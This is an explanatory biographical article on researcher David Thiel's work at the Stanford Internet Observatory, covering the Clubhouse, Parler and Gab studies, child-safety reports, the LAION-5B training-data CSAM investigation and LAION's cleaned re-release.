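The analysts recorded Clubhouse's network traffic with Wireshark, a free tool that displays the packets of data a device sends. When a user opened a room, the phone sent an encrypted request to Clubhouse and received two tokens, which work like temporary passes. The phone then used a token to connect to Agora, a company with headquarters in Shanghai and Silicon Valley that carried Clubhouse's audio. The phone also sent Agora small unencrypted packets that included the user's ID number and the room's. Anyone able to watch the network could match room numbers and learn which users were in the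 same conversation. In at least one case, the analysts saw room data go to servers they believed were in China.

The audio was encrypted on its way to Agora, but Agora's documentation indicated that the company would have the keys unless Clubhouse used end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation decode it. The analysts thought end-to-end encryption extremely unlikely, because Clubhouse would have had to distribute keys to all its users and had no system for doing so. They relied on documentation and inference for this finding, but saw the ID numbers directly in the traffic.

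Agora had acknowledged in a US regulatory filing that Chinese law would require it to help with national security and criminal investigations. It also said it stored no audio and only the user data it needed for billing and monitoring network quality. The analysts pointed out that the government's ability to get data did not mean it had done so, and they reported no case in which it had. They thought the government probably could not obtain recordings that Clubhouse kept in the United States.

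Unlike Thiel's 2007 disclosure of the VLC flaw, the observatory's disclosure of these flaws came before Clubhouse had finished fixing them. The observatory didn't wait because it considered the flaws easy to find and an immediate risk to users. It reported other flaws privately and promised to publish them once Clubhouse had fixed them or a deadline had passed. Clubhouse replied that only a small percentage of its traffic was affected, and that within 72 hours it would add encryption and stop the app from contacting Chinese servers. The observatory published the reply without verifying it.

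### Parler and Gab

Thiel was first author on reports about two social networks that attracted people who disliked the moderation on Facebook and Twitter. Parler launched in 2018 and promised not to moderate, fact-check or remove posts. Some of the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had used Parler to coordinate. Amazon then stopped hosting it, citing its lack of moderation.

Thiel and colleagues had begun studying Parler during the 2020 election, and they used three datasets from the site. The Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Parler's First 13 Million Users*, reports that user profiles included 802 moderators on 9 January, or about one for every 16,000 of an estimated 13 million users. Parler's policies had moderators respond mainly to users' complaints instead of looking for bad posts. So Parler did have moderation, despite its promise, but not much. The profiles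 don't show how many of the 802 were active.

Many of the busiest accounts posted automatically, for instance by republishing a website's news feed. Networks of fake accounts advertised "Trump coin" scams and profiles on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. New users arrived in bursts, often after Twitter or another large platform labelled or removed posts. Some bursts came from Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and another consisted of Japanese-language accounts devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

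Gab, which opened in 2016, had a more extreme audience. In *Gabufacturing Dissent*, Thiel and McCain (2022) found that it grew slowly and lost money until the Capitol attack. Then Parler went offline, Facebook and Twitter suspended prominent right-wing accounts, and Gab gained a surge of users and thousands of new paid subscriptions and donations. The extra income may have totaled millions of dollars and kept the company solvent, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab*. Gab spent some of it on events such as AFPAC, a white nationalist conference.

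Thiel and McCain also found open praise of Nazism and calls for violence against minorities, some of it in groups meant to be mainstream. Much of this resembled the content of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site. The internet companies Cloudflare and Epik had refused to serve Stormfront but still did business with Gab. Earlier researchers had concluded that Gab mattered little for organising offline events. That conclusion was out of date by 2022, because Gab's groups for "trucker convoy" protests against vaccine rules had tens of thousands of members.

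The report is relevant to a long-running dispute over deplatforming, the removal of people or groups from a service. Supporters argue that it protects the larger community and cuts off an extremist's audience. Critics argue that it pushes people into places where nobody challenges them. The surge at Gab and the bursts of new users at Parler partly support the critics. But the suspensions, Parler's shutdown and the shock of the attack came within days of one another, so the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed to Gab's surge. Gab's growth also doesn't show how many suspended users joined no other service, or whether those who moved became more extreme. Thiel and McCain called for more analysis before anyone drew conclusions about radicalisation.

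## Child-safety research at Stanford and the end of the post

Thiel's most widely reported work at the observatory dealt with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. He already had some experience with the subject. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his security work at Facebook and Instagram had come to include dealing with stalking and sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. He also said he had moved to Stanford about three and a half years before the interview on 29 December 2023, or around the middle of 2020.

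US law doesn't allow most researchers to look at CSAM, even to confirm what it is. They rely instead on hash matching, in which software computes a file's fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal files. Even in disinformation studies, the observatory already ran all the social media images it collected through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, to protect its staff and avoid storing illegal files. In 2023 Thiel also began using these scans to measure how widespread CSAM was.

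### Three reports in the summer of 2023

*Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 7 June 2023) examined networks of accounts whose operators, apparently minors, advertised sexual images of themselves for sale. Instagram was the main platform, and its recommendation algorithms helped connect buyers with sellers. PhotoDNA detected known CSAM on public Twitter profiles, though Twitter's own safeguards should have blocked it. The researchers told Twitter's trust and safety team, which dealt with the lapse, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online*.

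A smaller check later that year, described in Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*, found 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram, and 81 likely sellers on Twitter. The first study had found more sellers, but it took months, while the researchers gathered most of the new data in a week, so the drop is poor evidence that the networks had shrunk. The researchers also couldn't confirm that Twitter's repair had held, because Twitter had in effect closed its data service for academics, which they needed to scan for known images automatically. One supposed 14-year-old turned out to be an adult, which supports the researchers' suspicion that some sellers were posing as minors.

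The researchers opposed two remedies popular with lawmakers. They argued that restricting end-to-end encryption would not help much, because most of the advertising took place in public, and that age checks on Instagram would do little, because the pictures posted there were not themselves explicit. They wanted both companies to employ human investigators who could follow the networks as they changed, and to share warning signs with other platforms.

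The second report, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), came out on 24 June and covered what would happen once image generators could produce realistic CSAM. Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff worked at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual exploitation. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff attributed the problem largely to rapid progress among open-source developers, whose models anyone could download and alter. They predicted that sexual images indistinguishable from photographs would be common "in the very near future", and proposed technical safeguards for the makers of image models.

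The prediction held up well. Within months the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, reported that even trained analysts could not tell some generated images from real ones. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the harm such images do, cites the Thorn report among the early warnings. Mithani (2025) noted in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that by September 2025 the IWF was also finding generated videos. Riana Pfefferkorn, a research scholar at the observatory, drew on the Thorn report for a paper about how US law applies to generated images, and thanks Thiel for help with the technical background.

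The third report, *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (Thiel and DiResta, 2023), examined the Fediverse, a collection of independently run servers whose users can follow and message one another. Mastodon is its best-known software. Over two days, Thiel and DiResta found 112 matches for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nearly 2,000 posts with hashtags associated with trading it. They reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

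Volunteers run most Fediverse servers, and they had few moderation tools and no built-in way to report CSAM to a child-safety organisation. Existing scanning systems are designed for one company with one set of servers. A single post may be copied to thousands of Fediverse servers, and a central scanning service would struggle if each submitted the same picture. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford researchers sound alarm on Mastodon’s significant child sexual abuse material problem* (2023) reported that the problem was bigger there than on centralised networks such as Twitter or Instagram. The two-day scan is weak support for that comparison, since the researchers did not run the same test on the large platforms.

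### The LAION-5B study

Thiel's study of LAION-5B had the largest effect. LAION-5B is a list of links to about 5.85 billion images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION compiled for training AI models. Each entry also has the caption the image's website gave it and some data, such as the image's size and a score for how likely it is to be sexually explicit. The list doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them first. LAION's developers took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used software to discard entries whose caption didn't fit the image. Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

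People had long suspected that the list included illegal images. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone complained about one entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and waited seven months for an answer. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later came across a disturbing caption and alerted Thiel. PhotoDNA found nothing in the first sample, but Thiel began a systematic search in about September 2023.

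In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published on 20 December 2023, Thiel combined several kinds of automatic detection. He started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. It fetched and fingerprinted the images, so Stanford neither downloaded nor viewed them at this stage. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which still match after someone has resized a picture or saved it in another format.

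The matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts may legally view such images. They removed false positives and marked pictures in which they could not judge a person's age. Thiel then used the confirmed matches to select similar entries for further scanning, so even one false match, such as a photo of a toaster in his example, would have spoiled the next round.

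Hash lists only cover images that somebody has already catalogued. To look for uncatalogued images, Thiel also used a Thorn classifier, a program that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. He ran it in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. For a last check, NCMEC lent him a list of cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file. LAION's data included hashes of the same kind, so he could compare the two lists without downloading any images.

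He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed entries are only about one in 5.8 million, but possession of CSAM is a crime in most countries, and each image records the abuse of a real child. Some of the links led to mainstream social networks and adult video sites. Thiel suspected that many of those images were posted before the sites began scanning uploads, or before the images were added to hash lists. He suggested that platforms scan their old content.

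### How many images were there?

Thiel called his result a "significant undercount". The industry's hash lists are incomplete, programs that judge whether a picture is explicit make mistakes, and he did not have access to LAION's original collection of images. Around 30% of the links he checked were also dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as the rest, the dead links alone would make the original number about 43% higher than the number he could detect. Thiel told Hendrix that it was reasonable to add 30 to 50%, though his "gut feeling" was that the real total might be two to five times what he had found.

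LAION came to a different conclusion when it released a cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024. It compared its entries with lists from C3P and the IWF, and with hashes that Thiel supplied (LAION, 2024).

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total without duplicates | | 2,236 |

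The 2,236 links included Thiel's 1,008. LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead by then, and argued that the figure refuted claims of many thousands.

LAION and Thiel were partly counting different things. A link that is dead today can't lead anyone to an illegal image, but it may have worked when a company downloaded the pictures to train a model. LAION's total also covers only images that somebody had already identified, and its method matched only exact copies. The table shows how much this can miss, since at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links matched Thiel's short list but neither of the two much longer ones. Some of these may be false positives, because outside organisations had not confirmed all his suspected entries. Still, 2,236 is not a convincing upper limit for everything the dataset contained, though Thiel's higher figures are guesses.

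### What the images did to the models

The effect of these images on what image generators can do is less clear. A model that has learned from legal pictures of children and legal pornography may be able to combine the two, and Thiel wrote that the CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond this. He thought it probably had some influence, and was particularly worried about pictures that appeared many times in the dataset, because a model might learn to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

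In response to the findings, Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Thiel criticised most. Google said it had used an older LAION dataset only for its first Imagen research model, which it never released.

Thiel recommended that anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B delete it or have a suitable organisation clean it. He also wanted websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In Fortune (2023), he singled out CivitAI, a site popular with people who make AI pornography. He advised developers of future datasets to check images against lists of known CSAM while collecting them. IT World Canada quotes the report's broader recommendation that datasets on this scale should ideally stay in research settings,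 and that models for the public should be trained on more carefully chosen material.

### LAION's reply and the cleaned dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. In its first statement, LAION (2023) pointed out that it distributed only links, defended its "rigorous filters" and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve them. Thiel agreed that LAION had tried to filter its data. But one of its filters looked for concepts such as "underaged", a legal term that an image model had never really learned to recognise. He thought LAION could have removed every known image while building the dataset if it had taken advice from a child-safety organisation.

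LAION also complained about how it had found out. A Bloomberg journalist told it about the problem one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Thiel had followed coordinated disclosure with the VLC flaw in 2007, and LAION argued that the observatory should have warned it before publishing, too. The complaint is fair, because LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner. The observatory had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could ask websites to take down the images, but copies of the dataset were still available. Thiel doesn't seem to have answered the criticism in public.

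By the end of the project he had given up on fixing the datasets by deleting the entries that linked to CSAM. The sites that host such datasets keep a record of every change, so a published correction would give readers a list of those links. He told 404 Media that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, though researchers might have a case for keeping copies.

For the new release, Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed the 2,236 links along with about 65 million other entries that its software had flagged as suspicious, so that comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which few are illegal. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. Owners of old copies can use the new release to clean them. LAION thanked Thiel, who had supplied hashes and information about his findings.

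Thiel praised the improvements but wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn next, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation", though a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley had recently asked the company why the model was still available. By Thiel's 2023 estimate, people had already built thousands of other models from version 1.5 before it was removed.

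Researchers have since used the cleaned dataset, for example in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in another collection, which had been available for download since 2019, and compared its findings with Stanford's.

Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had published it, and he argued that companies with closed models should let outsiders audit their training data too. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) finds that developers have instead become more guarded about their data, and suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be a reason. Stability AI, for instance, described the training data for a 2024 model only in vague terms.

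### The CyberTipline report

Thiel's last major child-safety report at Stanford came out on 22 April 2024 (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). He was third of nine authors, and his share of the work is unknown. The report covers the CyberTipline, the system online services use to report child exploitation to NCMEC, which passes the reports on to the police. US companies must report apparent CSAM once they know about it, but no law requires them to look for it.

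"The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem" presents the views of platforms, NCMEC and law enforcement. Facebook alone sent NCMEC more than 21 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2022. Police officers had trouble telling which reports were urgent, partly because many arrived with too little information. Privacy law makes the problem harder to fix, because if the government ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and throw out evidence they had found without a warrant.

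### The dispute over the observatory and Thiel's departure

In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford was "pulling the plug" on the observatory after House Republicans attacked its work on misinformation and elections. Stanford denied that it had shut down or dismantled the programme because of outside pressure. The observatory said in a statement that research on child safety would continue under Jeff Hancock, its faculty director, as would the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* and the annual conference. Hancock had already led the research team for the LAION-5B study.

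The two accounts are partly compatible. Stanford confirmed that Stamos, the observatory's founder, had stepped down as director and that the founding grants would soon run out. It also complained that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging legitimate research, so political pressure was at least part of the background. How much that pressure influenced Stanford's decisions is not public. The legal fight went on for another two years, until a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed a censorship suit against disinformation researchers. Techdirt's *renee diresta*, the site's collection of stories about DiResta, covered the case in July 2026.

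Thiel is also a co-author of a February 2025 article, "Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search". A data void is a search topic with few reliable results, and Google sometimes puts a warning above those results. Thiel and his co-authors ran 1.4 million searches and saw a warning on about 1% of them. The banner for unreliable results stopped appearing in August 2024, although the results had hardly changed. The article does not specify what each author contributed.

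Stanford University's biography of Thiel now lists him as the "former" chief technologist but gives no date for his departure. The Associated Press still described him as a Stanford researcher at the end of August 2024, so he probably left after that. The biography still lists him as a managing editor of the journal, a job that the Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children describes as shared. It is unclear whether he still does it or the entry is out of date. No announcement of his departure has turned up, nor has a later employer or any publication of his after February 2025.
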